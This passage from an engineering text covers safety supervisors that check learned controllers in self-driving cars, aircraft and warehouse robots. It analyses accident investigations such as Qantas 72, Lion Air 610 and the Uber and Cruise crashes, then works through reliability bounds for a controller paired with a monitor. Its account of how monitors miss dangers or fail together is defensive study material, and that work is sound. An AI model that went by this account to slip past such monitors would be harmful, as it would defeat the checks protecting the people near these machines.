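A supervisor with fixed rules can be too cautious for city streets. Suppose a pedestrian stands 1 m from a car's path and could step into it at 1.5 m/s, which takes 0.67 s. The car reacts in 0.3 s and brakes at 7 m/s². To be sure it can either stop in time or get past first, however far ahead the pedestrian is, the car must drive no faster than about 5 m/s, or 11 mph. A rule that treated every pedestrian as about to step out would make city driving very slow. A learned supervisor can predict that someone waiting at a bus stop is unlikely to step out, and let the car drive at a normal speed.

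It can also recognise dangers that a distance rule would miss. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning on a road whose driving lanes are clear. A free-space rule would let the car pass, whereas Waymo's vision-language model can prompt the car to turn round or take another route. Waymo presents that model as part of the driving system, but a learned supervisor could use the same kind of judgement.

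A supervisor that relies on a learned network becomes as hard to verify as the controller. An engineer can prove the pedestrian rule for every speed and distance, but can only test a network's judgement about bus stops. Engineers must also restart the tests if the supervisor's network changes, which removes one of the main advantages of a separate supervisor. A learned check is also open to the repeated attempts that Wan and colleagues warn about. Thirumalai's point about hallucination is a good argument for a separate check, but a learned check can make the same kind of error.

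Engineers can avoid much of this risk by limiting the learned part to rejecting trajectories that the fixed rules would allow. A wrong judgement then causes a false stop or misses an extra danger, but never weakens the rules. This works for the burning vehicle but not for the pedestrian, where the benefit comes from allowing a speed that the worst-case rule forbids, so safety depends on the network's prediction. Waymo's posts don't explain how its layer divides decisions between learned judgement and fixed limits.

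NVIDIA's approach should be easier to verify, but that advantage covers only the rules themselves. A rule about the distance to a pedestrian needs another component to detect the pedestrian, and in cars that is normally a neural network. If the network misses the pedestrian, the rule won't trigger.

### What the supervisors share with their controllers

Waymo uses cameras, lidar and radar, so if one sensor fails, the others may still detect a pedestrian. But redundant sensors alone do not make the supervisor independent of the controller. Waymo describes a model in which one part combines the sensor data and another generates both the trajectories and "signals for trajectory validation". This suggests the validation layer uses at least some of the controller's perception. If so, the validation layer could also miss a pedestrian who is missing from the combined data.

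Auto GCAS is more independent of the pilot it supervises in clear weather, when the pilot can look out of the window. In cloud, both rely on the aircraft's navigation unit.

Industrial vehicles can use a simpler arrangement, in which a safety scanner with its own electronics is wired directly to the motor drives, as on Bostelman and colleagues' vehicle. The scanner is more clearly independent of the controller than either car's supervisor, but it can only determine whether something is inside its protective field.

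| Supervisor | Sensors and localisation | Computer | Published performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Shares the navigation unit with the pilot's displays | Runs partly on the flight control computer | Count of saves and test recoveries, without miss or false alarm rates |
| Waymo's validation layer | Probably shares some perception; localisation not specified | Onboard, but separation not specified | No intervention, miss or false-stop rates in either post |
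| NVIDIA's classical stack | Not specified | Not specified | No rates in the announcement |
| Scanner on Bostelman and colleagues' vehicle | Own obstacle sensing; needs no map position | Own electronics | Test results, without operating rates |

### What a crash rate leaves out

Waymo reports that its cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. If that is right, it is strong evidence that the whole vehicle is safe, but it doesn't measure how well the validation layer works. Two fleets could each have one crash every ten million miles even if only one had a working supervisor. In the first, the controller makes a potentially fatal mistake once in a million miles, and the supervisor catches nine out of ten. In the second, the controller makes such a mistake once in ten million miles, and the supervisor catches none.

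A supervisor's miss rate is also harder to measure when the controller rarely makes dangerous mistakes. Over 200 million miles, the first fleet's controller would make about 200 of them. Even if the supervisor caught them all, its miss rate could still be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence. The second fleet's controller would make only 20, so even if its supervisor caught them all, the miss rate could be as high as 14%.

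To evaluate a supervisor, engineers need a record of each intervention, including the rejected command and the state the supervisor acted on. They can then work out what would have happened without the intervention. Lockheed Martin does this for F-16 activations, but it could not do its usual analysis of the three F-22 incidents because too little data from the onboard algorithm was available.

Checking whether a car's supervisor needed to intervene means simulating the trajectory it rejected. Waymo points out that replaying recorded traffic isn't enough, because the recorded vehicles don't react to what the car does. If the simulated drivers brake more readily than real ones, a necessary intervention may look like a false stop.

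Misses are harder to find because a supervisor records no intervention when it wrongly accepts a trajectory. Engineers can look for them in crashes and near misses, or insert dangerous trajectories into recorded situations and count how many the supervisor accepts. Waymo's Critic, a separate AI system, searches driving records for bad behaviour. But it derives from the same foundation model as the driving software, so the two may have some of the same blind spots. Human reviewers or a separately developed detector should therefore check a random sample of the drives in which the Critic found nothing wrong.

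## Accident investigations

After a serious accident, investigators reconstruct what the protective system measured, what it did and when. Their reports include failures of all four assumptions that justify trusting a supervisor: that it has full control over the commands, that its state is correct and fresh, that its fallback works, and that its software acts in time.

Human pilots flew the aircraft described here, and conventional software could move the controls when a measurement indicated danger. None of the aircraft had a learned controller, but the software resembles a robot's supervisor closely enough for its failures to be relevant.

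All the aircraft cases involve the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift, so the software pushes the nose down when the angle appears too large.

### False readings that passed a filter

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 ft. Three separate units supplied its flight computers with airspeed, angle of attack and other data. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigated, and the ATSB's *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011) gives this sequence in universal time:

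- **0440:26.** One unit starts sending intermittent false values, or spikes. The autopilot disconnects two seconds later.
- **0442:27.** The flight computers react to false angles of attack and push the nose down to 8.4° below the horizon. For about two seconds, the aircraft does not respond when the captain pulls back on his stick.
- **0445:08.** The computers push the nose down again, this time to about 3.5°.
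- **0532.** The crew lands at Learmonth in Western Australia.

The first dive threw almost everyone without a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 people suffered injuries, 12 of them serious.

The other two units worked normally throughout. The computers compared all three angles of attack but normally used the average of the first two in their calculations. If one of those two differed significantly from the other readings, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 s. This worked well for isolated spikes, but if a second spike came 1.2 s after the first, as the stored value expired, the computers could accept it as valid.

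A similar filter would be dangerous at the dock. Suppose the supervisor ignores any sudden jump in the distance to the edge, keeps the old distance for 0.2 s and then accepts the next reading. It would accept a false distance from a faulty sensor that reports 5 m every 0.2 s. The supervisor should wait until another source confirms the new reading, and stop the robot if that takes too long. On the A330, the median of the three angles would have excluded every spike, because only one unit was faulty.

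Freshness checks would not have caught the spikes, because the data were new. The faulty unit had probably attached the value of one quantity to the label of another, and it marked the false angles as valid. Its self-tests did not cover this kind of fault. A robot's software could make the same mistake by labeling the distance to a wall as the distance to the dock edge and sending it with a correct timestamp and sequence number.

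The ATSB never established what triggered the fault. It considered a software bug, a hardware fault and electromagnetic interference unlikely, and it had too little evidence to decide whether a high-energy particle had hit a chip. Airbus was still able to redesign the algorithm so that such spikes no longer cause a dive, and the unit's manufacturer improved the self-tests. Peer review, a safety assessment, tests and simulations in 1991 and 1992 had not revealed the flaw in the original algorithm.

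### Two frozen sensors and a correct third

On 27 November 2008, the crew of XL Airways Germany flight 888T took an Airbus A320 on a check flight from Perpignan before its planned return to its owner. The aircraft measured its angle of attack with three small vanes that turn with the airflow. According to *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, by the French investigation agency BEA, vanes 1 and 2 stopped moving at 32,000 ft and stayed fixed until the end of the flight. FlightGlobal attributes both failures to a rinse three days earlier, when a maintenance company left the sensors unprotected. Water entered at least two of them and later froze at altitude.

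The crew later tested the aircraft's stall protection by slowing down to the point where the protection should have taken over. From 16:44:30 local time, the speed fell from 136 to 99 knots in 35 s, and the stall warning sounded, according to the Aviation Safety Network. The protection did not activate, the crew lost control, and the aircraft hit the sea at 16:46, killing all seven people on board. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives gives the probable cause as the blocked sensors combined with an improvised test. The crew did not know about the blockage, and they ignored the speeds in the test programme at which they should have stopped, before the stall.

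Six years later, the same kind of fault had the opposite effect. On 5 November 2014, an Airbus A321 was climbing out of Bilbao when vanes 1 and 2 froze at about 4.5°. The *Interim Report* (2015) from the BFU, the German investigators, explains what followed. The protection acts at a lower angle as the aircraft's Mach number (its speed relative to the speed of sound) rises. By 0803:52, when the crew disengaged the autopilot, that angle had fallen to 4.2°, below the frozen reading. The protection pushed the nose down, and the rate of descent reached 4,000 ft/min although the co-pilot pulled the stick as far as three quarters of the way back. The commander then pulled it fully back and levelled off at 27,000 ft.

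The crew had to keep pulling for most of an hour. At 0836 they switched off data unit 3, which was connected to the only working vane. This made no difference, so they switched it on again. Technicians on the ground then suggested that readings 1 and 2 might be frozen. At 0859 the crew switched off unit 2, which disabled the protection. They could then control the aircraft without constant pulling, and they landed safely.

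The flight computers reject any reading that differs too much from the mean of all three. Suppose two frozen vanes read 4.5° and the third correctly reads 1.5°. The mean is 3.5°, so the correct reading is twice as far from it as the frozen ones. On the A321, the computers rejected the correct reading at 0804:54, a minute after the dive began, so the rejection did not cause the dive. The third reading could not have prevented the dive either, because the computers calculate with readings 1 and 2 alone as long as both pass the comparison. The A320's computers probably treated the readings the same way, because the two aircraft belong to the same family.

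The median would not have helped here, because it would have been one of the frozen values. A check for readings that never change would have been more likely to detect the fault. The A321's recorded angle stayed constant for about an hour and a half, whereas a working vane moves with every change in speed or attitude.

On 8 December 2014, Airbus instructed crews to switch off two of the three data units if this happened again, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made the procedure mandatory the next day. The procedure disables the protection and relies on the pilots. A flight manual revision hosted by EASA (2012) had already introduced a similar procedure for some aircraft in the family, but the crew of the A321 found nothing suitable in their handbook.

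### An automatic function that relied on one sensor

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack was too large. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time.

On 28 October 2018, technicians in Denpasar replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read 21° too high, and the installation test did not reveal the error. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew switched off the electric motor that moves the tail. After landing, they reported some faults but did not mention the continuous stall warning or switching off the motor.

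The aircraft left Jakarta the next morning as flight 610, with the same sensor. These are the main events in local time:

- **06:20.** The aircraft takes off. The captain's stall warning starts at once and continues for most of the flight.
- **06:25:27.** With the flaps retracted, MCAS pushes the nose down. It does so more than 20 times in the next six and a half minutes, and the captain keeps reversing its commands with a switch.
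- **06:30:54.** The first officer takes over. He reverses the commands too, but for shorter periods, so the tail moves further and further towards nose-down.
- **06:31:54.** The flight recorder stops as the aircraft dives into the sea. All 189 people on board die.

Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, investigated the first 737 MAX crash. A summary of its *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) attributes the loss of control to MCAS receiving data only from the faulty sensor. On 10 March 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia after its left sensor failed just after take-off. According to Fear of Landing's *The BEA Weighs In*, the French BEA concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had broken the sensor. The two faults had different causes, a calibration error in the first crash and a probable bird strike in the second, but either was enough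 to give MCAS wrong data because it used only one sensor.

Boeing had also relied on the pilots to correct MCAS if it malfunctioned. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing followed official US guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air pilots took longer, and KNKT concluded that the assumption was wrong. The flight manual and the training did not mention MCAS. A warehouse operator would make a similar mistake by relying on staff to press an emergency stop whenever the supervisor steered a robot the wrong way.

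Boeing's revised software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and leaves MCAS off if they disagree. Two sensors are enough for this because the pilots can fly without MCAS. The software also prevents MCAS from repeatedly pushing the nose down in response to the same high reading. This limit matters even with good sensors. On Lion Air flight 610, the captain could reverse each command, but MCAS kept issuing new ones until the crew's corrections were too small to counter them.

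### Emergency braking that was switched off or too late

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds:

- **5.6 s before impact.** The system detects the woman, who is pushing a bicycle across the road. It first classifies her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian.
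- **1.2 s before impact.** The system determines that a collision is imminent and that it can no longer avoid one within its braking limits. It leaves the emergency to the operator.
- **About 1 s before impact.** The operator, who has been streaming a television show on her phone, looks up.
- **0.02 s before impact.** She starts to steer. The car hits the woman at 39 mph.

Volvo had equipped the car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which might have helped, but these were inactive while Uber's system was driving. Commands from Uber's computer therefore reached the brakes and throttle without an independent check. The NTSB found that Uber had removed a layer of safety without fully replacing it.

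Uber's own system was designed to suppress braking for one second after detecting an emergency, partly to allow time to verify the danger. If a crash was unavoidable, it did not brake hard merely to reduce the impact. At a constant 39 mph, the car would have been about 21 m from the woman 1.2 s before impact. Braking immediately at 7 m/s², Uber's limit for ordinary braking, would have cut the impact speed to about 7 mph. With a one-second delay, the impact speed would still have been about 36 mph. Real brakes need a moment to build up force, so the benefit of braking immediately would have been somewhat smaller, but still large.

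The system also estimated the woman's movement poorly. Each time it changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated an unknown object as stationary and could predict that a bicyclist in a traffic lane would continue along it. Its sensors kept supplying fresh positions, but its prediction did not include her steady movement across the road. The dock robot would also brake too late if it treated someone walking towards it as stationary.

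The operator was the remaining fallback. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing factors. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But people typically become inattentive when they monitor a system that usually works, and Uber had recently reduced its crews from two operators to one.

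After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking available during automated driving, retained an object's history when its classification changed, restored the second operator and monitored operators' attention in real time. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its new software would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. At 45 mph, the car would then have been about 80 m from the point of impact, far enough to stop with gentle braking of 2.5 m/s². The claim is plausible, but Uber's engineers already knew the details of the crash when they tested for it, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle a different one.

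### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), its software then misclassified the accident as a side collision and started to pull over, with the woman pinned underneath. The taxi dragged her 20 ft (about 6 m). She survived with severe injuries.

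Exponent, an engineering consultancy, found three errors behind the car's decision to move. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of it had hit her and was wrong about its own position. The fallback, pulling over, worked as intended. Pulling over is sensible after a minor side collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard, but it was dangerous here because the software chose it for the wrong situation.

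This evidence is weaker than an official investigation's. Cruise hired both Exponent and the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm's clients include both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits General Motors'. Koopman (2024), who analyzed the crash using the published material, notes that the technical part is redacted. Still, Cruise had little reason to invent errors in its own software, so the basic account is credible.

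California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, the regulator said, the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. In November, Cruise recalled its cars to make them stay still after a collision like this one.

The crash also shows a gap in the proofs for supervisors, which no longer apply once a car has left the safe set, as it has when it is on top of a person. Engineers therefore have to design the behaviour after a collision separately. For the dock robot, standing still is a much better default than driving to a parking place, because the robot can do it without knowing where the person is. But standing still can do harm if a wheel is on someone's foot, so staff need a way to release the brakes and push the robot off by hand.

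### Why accidents don't give failure rates

Both car cases involved automated driving, which normally relies on neural networks to recognise objects. But the one-second delay, the loss of tracking history and the decision to pull over after a side collision all came from engineers' design choices. The investigations are therefore good evidence of how protective systems fail, whatever controller they supervise, but almost no evidence of how often learned controllers make dangerous mistakes.

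Accident reports rarely record how often the same system worked. To calculate a failure rate, engineers also need the hours of operation and the number of times the protection had to act. The BFU had data from several airlines on how often angle-of-attack sensors produced suspiciously constant values, but each analysis used a different method. The BFU had not yet determined how likely a similar incident was when it published its interim report.

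The ATSB reported that the flaw in the filter caused one accident in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. With only one event, the 90% confidence interval for the rate runs from about one accident in 6 million hours to one in 550 million. The data units had produced this type of spike on three known occasions in 128 million hours of use, and only one led to a dive, so the chance that such a fault causes a dive could be anything from about 2% to 86%. Airbus has since replaced the algorithm, so neither estimate applies to aircraft flying today.

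Earlier faults without injuries could have revealed two of these problems before the accidents. The data unit on Qantas flight 72 had failed in the same way on the same aircraft in September 2006, then worked normally after its power was switched off and on. The Lion Air crew flying the day before the crash overcame MCAS, but their report left out the most important symptoms. A warehouse that restarts a robot after an unexplained stop can miss the same kind of warning. An engineer should examine the supervisor's records after every such stop, before the robot drives near the dock again.

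## Calculating the reliability of controller and supervisor together

Accident reports rarely give failure rates, so engineers have to calculate how often a supervised robot is likely to cause an accident. They can calculate this per demand, meaning a situation where the robot must act to avoid an accident, such as a person stepping into the aisle. Leaving aside harm from the supervisor's own interventions, an accident happens only if the controller mishandles a demand and the supervisor doesn't correct it. The probabilities of these two failures can be multiplied only if the failures are independent. In that case, if each fails on one demand in 1,000, both fail on one demand in a million.

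### Why failure probabilities cannot be multiplied

As with two obstacle sensors, multiplying is correct only if the failures are independent. They usually aren't, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose neither ever fails on 90% of demands. The other 10% involve people kneeling in a dusty aisle, and on these each fails once in 100 times. Overall, each still fails on one demand in 1,000. But the share of demands on which both fail is

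0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

which is ten times what multiplication predicted.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula for two fallible channels, A and B:

p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Here p_A and p_B are the overall failure probabilities, and θ_A and θ_B are the channels' probabilities of failing on a particular demand. The covariance is positive when the same demands tend to be hard for both. It is 0.000009 in the example, but engineers would rarely know it for a real robot. Hiring separate teams to write the two programs doesn't justify assuming that they fail independently. Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, calls the evidence against assuming independence "overwhelming", even for software from unconnected vendors.

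### A supervisor that may have no faults

Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking whether the simpler channel has any faults, instead of how often it fails. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim it was free of faults. It was allowed to fail on up to one demand in 1,000. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design faults.

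They call a channel perfect if it will never fail, however long it is in use. For the dock robot, let p_A be the probability that the controller fails on a random demand. From here on, let p_B be the probability that the supervisor is not perfect. For now, assume that the supervisor's measurements are correct and that braking works. The argument has four steps:

1. If the controller handles the demand correctly, there is no accident.
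2. If the supervisor is perfect, there is no accident either.
3. An accident therefore requires the controller to fail and the supervisor to be imperfect.
4. A supervisor is either perfect on all demands or imperfect on all of them. If p_A and p_B are known, the controller's failure on one demand gives no information about whether the supervisor is perfect, so the probability of both is p_A × p_B.

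If the controller fails on one demand in 1,000 and the supervisor has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the probability of an accident is at most

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per demand.

The bound holds even if the failures aren't independent. An imperfect supervisor might fail on exactly the same demands as the controller, but step 3 already counts all those demands as accidents. The bound also holds however many commands the controller issues, since a perfect supervisor rejects every unsafe one.

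The disadvantage is that the bound does not count the mistakes that an imperfect supervisor does catch. Once engineers know that the supervisor has a fault, p_B is 1 and the bound is no better than for the controller alone. The argument is therefore of little use for a large learned supervisor, because nobody could credibly claim that it has no faults. It suits a short program that compares a distance with a braking formula.

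The result is also an average over the supervisors that engineers might have built. Popov shows that, under these assumptions, the pair has a 99% chance of never failing and a 1% chance of failing as often as the controller. Suppose a fleet of robots with the same supervisor meets 100,000 demands a year. The average is one accident a year, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of about 100 a year. Every robot runs the same program, so a larger fleet does not spread this risk.

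### Doubt about the two numbers

Step 4 treats p_A and p_B as known, but engineers can only estimate them, and doubts about one may affect their estimate of the other. In Littlewood and Rushby's example, an assessor who sees the complex channel fail in testing may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would also make a fault in the simple channel more likely.

Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the developers understood the requirements well or badly. If they understood them well, p_A is 0.0002 and p_B is 0.002. If they understood them badly, p_A is 0.0018 and p_B is 0.018. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of the product is 0.0000164, which is 64% more than the product of the averages.

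Littlewood and Rushby's remedy is to set aside a probability C for mistakes that affect both channels, and to assume that any such mistake makes both fail every time. The bound becomes

C + p_A × p_B,

where p_A and p_B are now the assessor's average estimates. They suggest 0.00001 as a cautious value for C, which matches a limit that British nuclear regulators recommend for claims about common-cause faults. With the same p_A and p_B as above, the total is 0.00002. Better channels can't reduce it much further. Even if p_A and p_B were both 0.0001, their product would be only one in 100 million, but the total would still be about 0.00001.

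*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) addresses doubt about p_A and p_B. Littlewood and Rushby sum up one of Povyakalo and Littlewood's results as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 0.0001 and 90% confident that p_B is below 0.0001, the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the pair's failure probability is below one in 100 million. This holds however the doubts are related. But it leaves up to a 15% chance that the true probability is higher, with no limit on how much higher, so it doesn't give an average accident rate.

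### Adding the risk of a wrong state

Even a perfect program can let the robot drive off the dock if its position data are wrong. Suppose there is a 0.0001 chance per demand that the sensed state is wrong by more than its stated bound. "Perfect" now has to mean that the supervisor never fails while the state is within that bound. An accident then requires either a wrong state, or a controller failure together with an imperfect supervisor. The total is at most

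0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00011 per demand.

The added term comes from the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. Littlewood and Rushby's formula for two channels does not include this term, but their analysis of systems where a monitor watches a working channel adds a similar one for failures of shared sensors and other mechanisms. That analysis uses failures per hour instead of per demand.

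Sensing accounts for 91% of the total risk. Cutting the chance of an imperfect supervisor from 1% to 0.1% would lower the total by only 8%, while halving the sensing risk would lower it by 45%. Engineers who have already verified a short supervisor should therefore work on the sensors next.

The sensing term may be much too pessimistic, because it counts every wrong state as an accident even if the controller is driving safely. If wrong states and controller failures were independent, both would occur on only one demand in ten million, but a shared sensor makes them coincide far more often. If the controller fails in one in ten cases where the supervisor's state is wrong, the sensing term is 0.00001, the same size as the other term. Engineers can estimate this fraction by injecting sensor faults and recording how often the controller fails. But they can use the smaller figure only if a mistaken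 intervention is harmless. Some are dangerous, as when MCAS pushed the nose down because of a false reading, although the pilots had made no mistake.

The union bound can also include the probability that the fallback fails. On Desai and colleagues' simulated drone, the fallback came too late in about 24% of emergencies. At that rate, fallback failures would add 0.001 × 0.24 = 0.00024 to the dock robot's risk per demand, more than twice the other terms combined.

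### What testing can show

The 3/n rule for position errors applies here too, so 30,000 independent demands without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.0001. If the probability were exactly 0.0001, the chance of no failures would be 0.9999^30,000, or about 5%. If one failure occurs, the same bound requires about 47,000 demands in total.

Littlewood and Rushby consider random testing feasible down to about this level. The tests must present each kind of demand as often as it occurs in real use, and the testers must be able to judge reliably whether the system responded correctly. At ten demands per shift, testing would take 3,000 robot shifts, or about a month for 100 robots each working one shift a day.

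Without the argument about perfection, it would take 300,000 failure-free demands to show that the pair fails on fewer than one demand in 100,000. With the argument, about 3,000 are enough to support the controller's figure of 0.001, and analysis of the supervisor's code supplies most of the remaining evidence. The sensing figure of 0.0001 now requires the most testing, about 30,000 demands in which the sensing error, measured against an accurate reference for the robot's true state, never exceeds the bound.

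### What retraining changes

When engineers retrain the controller, they don't have to repeat the supervisor's proof, but they do have to measure again how well the supervisor works. The usual measure is coverage, the fraction of the controller's dangerous mistakes that the supervisor corrects. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, point out that two versions of a program can produce different outputs from the same input, so a checker faces different cases when the program changes. They also observe that engineers tend to accept simple checkers as good practice and examine claims about them less closely than claims about duplicate programs.

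Suppose the dock robot's supervisor corrects 95% of mistakes involving people in plain view and 20% of those involving people behind shelves. In a year, the original controller makes 900 plain-view mistakes and 100 hidden ones. The supervisor corrects 875 of the 1,000, so its coverage is 87.5%, and 125 accidents remain. Retraining reduces the plain-view mistakes to 100 but raises the hidden ones to 160. The controller now makes 260 mistakes, but the supervisor corrects 127 of them. Coverage falls to 49%, and accidents rise to 133.

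Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) observed this effect in simulation in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. They saved five versions of a neural network as it learned to drive a car, and paired each with the same safety monitor, a conventional program that detected obstacles with lidar and braked. The neural network used other sensors. Each version drove 2,400 test trips without the monitor. The researchers then replayed the trips and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before each crash.

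The table compares the second version with the fifth, which had more training.

| Traffic | Crashes per km, controller alone | Monitor's coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

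With twice as many vehicles, the fifth version of the controller crashed 26% less often than the second without the monitor, but 18% more often with it. Engineers who measured the monitor's coverage on the second version and applied it to the fifth would have predicted 0.107 crashes per km, averaged over all traffic levels. The actual rate was 0.174, so their prediction would have been 39% too low.

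These numbers don't carry over to real cars. Even the best version crashed about once every 3.4 km without the monitor, and all five versions came from a single course of training. The 4% increase in normal traffic could easily be chance, because each version made only 600 trips at each traffic level. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can happen, not that it is common. They conclude that engineers have to assess the controller and monitor together after every change to the controller.

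The bound p_A × p_B is less sensitive to retraining because p_B is the probability that the supervisor is imperfect, rather than the share of mistakes it catches. A perfect supervisor corrects every kind of mistake, so a new mix of mistakes doesn't matter. But engineers still have to measure p_A again, which takes about 3,000 new demands to support a figure of 0.001. They also have to check the sensing term again, since the retrained controller may drive where localisation is worse. The bound doesn't help with a monitor like the one in this simulation, which was clearly imperfect because it missed at least a quarter of crashes in most tests.

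### Harm from needless interventions

So far, the calculation has ignored accidents caused by false stops. If the dock robot brakes suddenly, its load may fall on someone or a forklift may hit it from behind. Terrosi and colleagues mention similar rear-end collisions in road tests of automated cars, but their simulated monitor could only prevent crashes, not cause them.

Needless interventions can matter even if each is unlikely to hurt anyone, because they can happen when there is no real danger. Suppose the robot meets one demand per shift. By the calculation above, it has at most 0.00011 accidents per shift. If it also makes one false stop per shift, and one in 10,000 false stops injures someone, they add 0.0001 accidents per shift, which nearly doubles that upper bound. The supervisor is still worth having, since the controller alone would cause 0.001 accidents per shift, but gentler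 braking would help almost as much as better sensors.

Littlewood and Rushby multiply the rate of missed dangers by the harm each miss causes, and add the same product for needless interventions. They argue that a monitor needs either a very strong claim that it never intervenes needlessly, or interventions that do little harm. A supervisor that plans for the worst possible command makes false stops by design and can't meet the first condition, so its engineers have to make the stops less harmful.

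American Airlines flight 903 shows how harmful a needless intervention can be. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of this Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as impossible, so it registered them as a failed data connection and triggered a reset that blanked the main instrument displays for a while. The roll rates were real, but the monitor had followed its rule correctly, so proving its code correct would not have prevented the reset.

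Suppressing alarms can be dangerous too. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed between the tanks instead, which would have revealed the problem earlier and seems unlikely to cause false alarms.

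### Objections to a probability of perfection

A 1% chance of imperfection can mean, according to Littlewood and Rushby, that 1% of all the programs the same development process might have produced would be faulty. The chance applies to this set of possible programs, since any one finished program either has a fault or doesn't. The share can't be measured because developers don't build many supervisors for one robot and count the faulty ones, so in practice the 1% is an expert's degree of belief.

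Littlewood and Rushby consider a probability of imperfection between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible for thoroughly analysed software, but admit that nobody has experience in assessing such values. Later work, including *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection*, deals with how to support these claims. How much testing can contribute depends on how often the fault would cause a failure. Suppose an assessor starts with a 10% belief that the supervisor has a fault that would cause a failure on one demand in 1,000. After 3,000 failure-free demands, that belief should fall to about 0.5%. If the fault would cause a failure only once in a million demands, the belief should stay at almost 10%. The evidence for perfection therefore has to come mainly from proofs and from keeping the program short.

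Popov criticises the assumption that an imperfect channel fails whenever the other channel does. It implies that the supervisor is either perfect or no better than the controller, which is hard to believe of a simple, carefully checked program. The assumption is acceptable in the original bound because it is deliberately pessimistic there, and Popov proves that it stays pessimistic after tests without failures. But after other tests it can give far too optimistic results. If the controller makes one dangerous mistake and the supervisor corrects it, the assumption implies that the supervisor must be perfect, since an imperfect one would have failed. Engineers should therefore use the assumption to calculate the bound, but not to draw conclusions from successful interventions.

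A single failure also disproves the claim that the supervisor is perfect, even if it causes no accident. Suppose the supervisor wrongly accepts a command to drive towards a person, but the controller brakes in time at the next step. Then p_B becomes 1, and the bound rises from 0.00001 to 0.001. Littlewood and Rushby accept that a failure in the final tests means replacing the whole channel.

The calculation may also not need the supervisor to be perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, relax this requirement to "quasi-perfect". Suppose engineers are 99% sure that the supervisor fails on at most one demand in a million, rather than 99% sure that it never fails. By the union bound, this change adds at most 0.000001 to the risk, which is less than 1% of the total with sensing included. A rare failure in testing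 would still be strong evidence against the claim, but the engineers would not have to argue that failure is impossible.

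## Safety cases and standards

Before the dock robot starts work, its manufacturer has to combine all this evidence into a safety case that other people can check. Engineers usually draw it as a tree, with one claim about the whole system at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the ends of the branches. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) lists existing uses of safety cases, including for British nuclear plants and military aircraft, mining vehicles in the Australian state of Victoria, and medical devices in the United States.

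### The claims for the dock robot

The top claim has to state the conditions under which it holds. For the dock robot, it might be that in this warehouse, on a dry floor and at up to 1.5 m/s, the risk of the robot driving off the dock or into a person stays below an agreed limit. The four premises support this claim, and each needs narrower claims beneath it:

1. Every command to the motors passes through the supervisor.
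   - No other program on the robot can send a motor command.
   - Remote control and maintenance modes use the same path.
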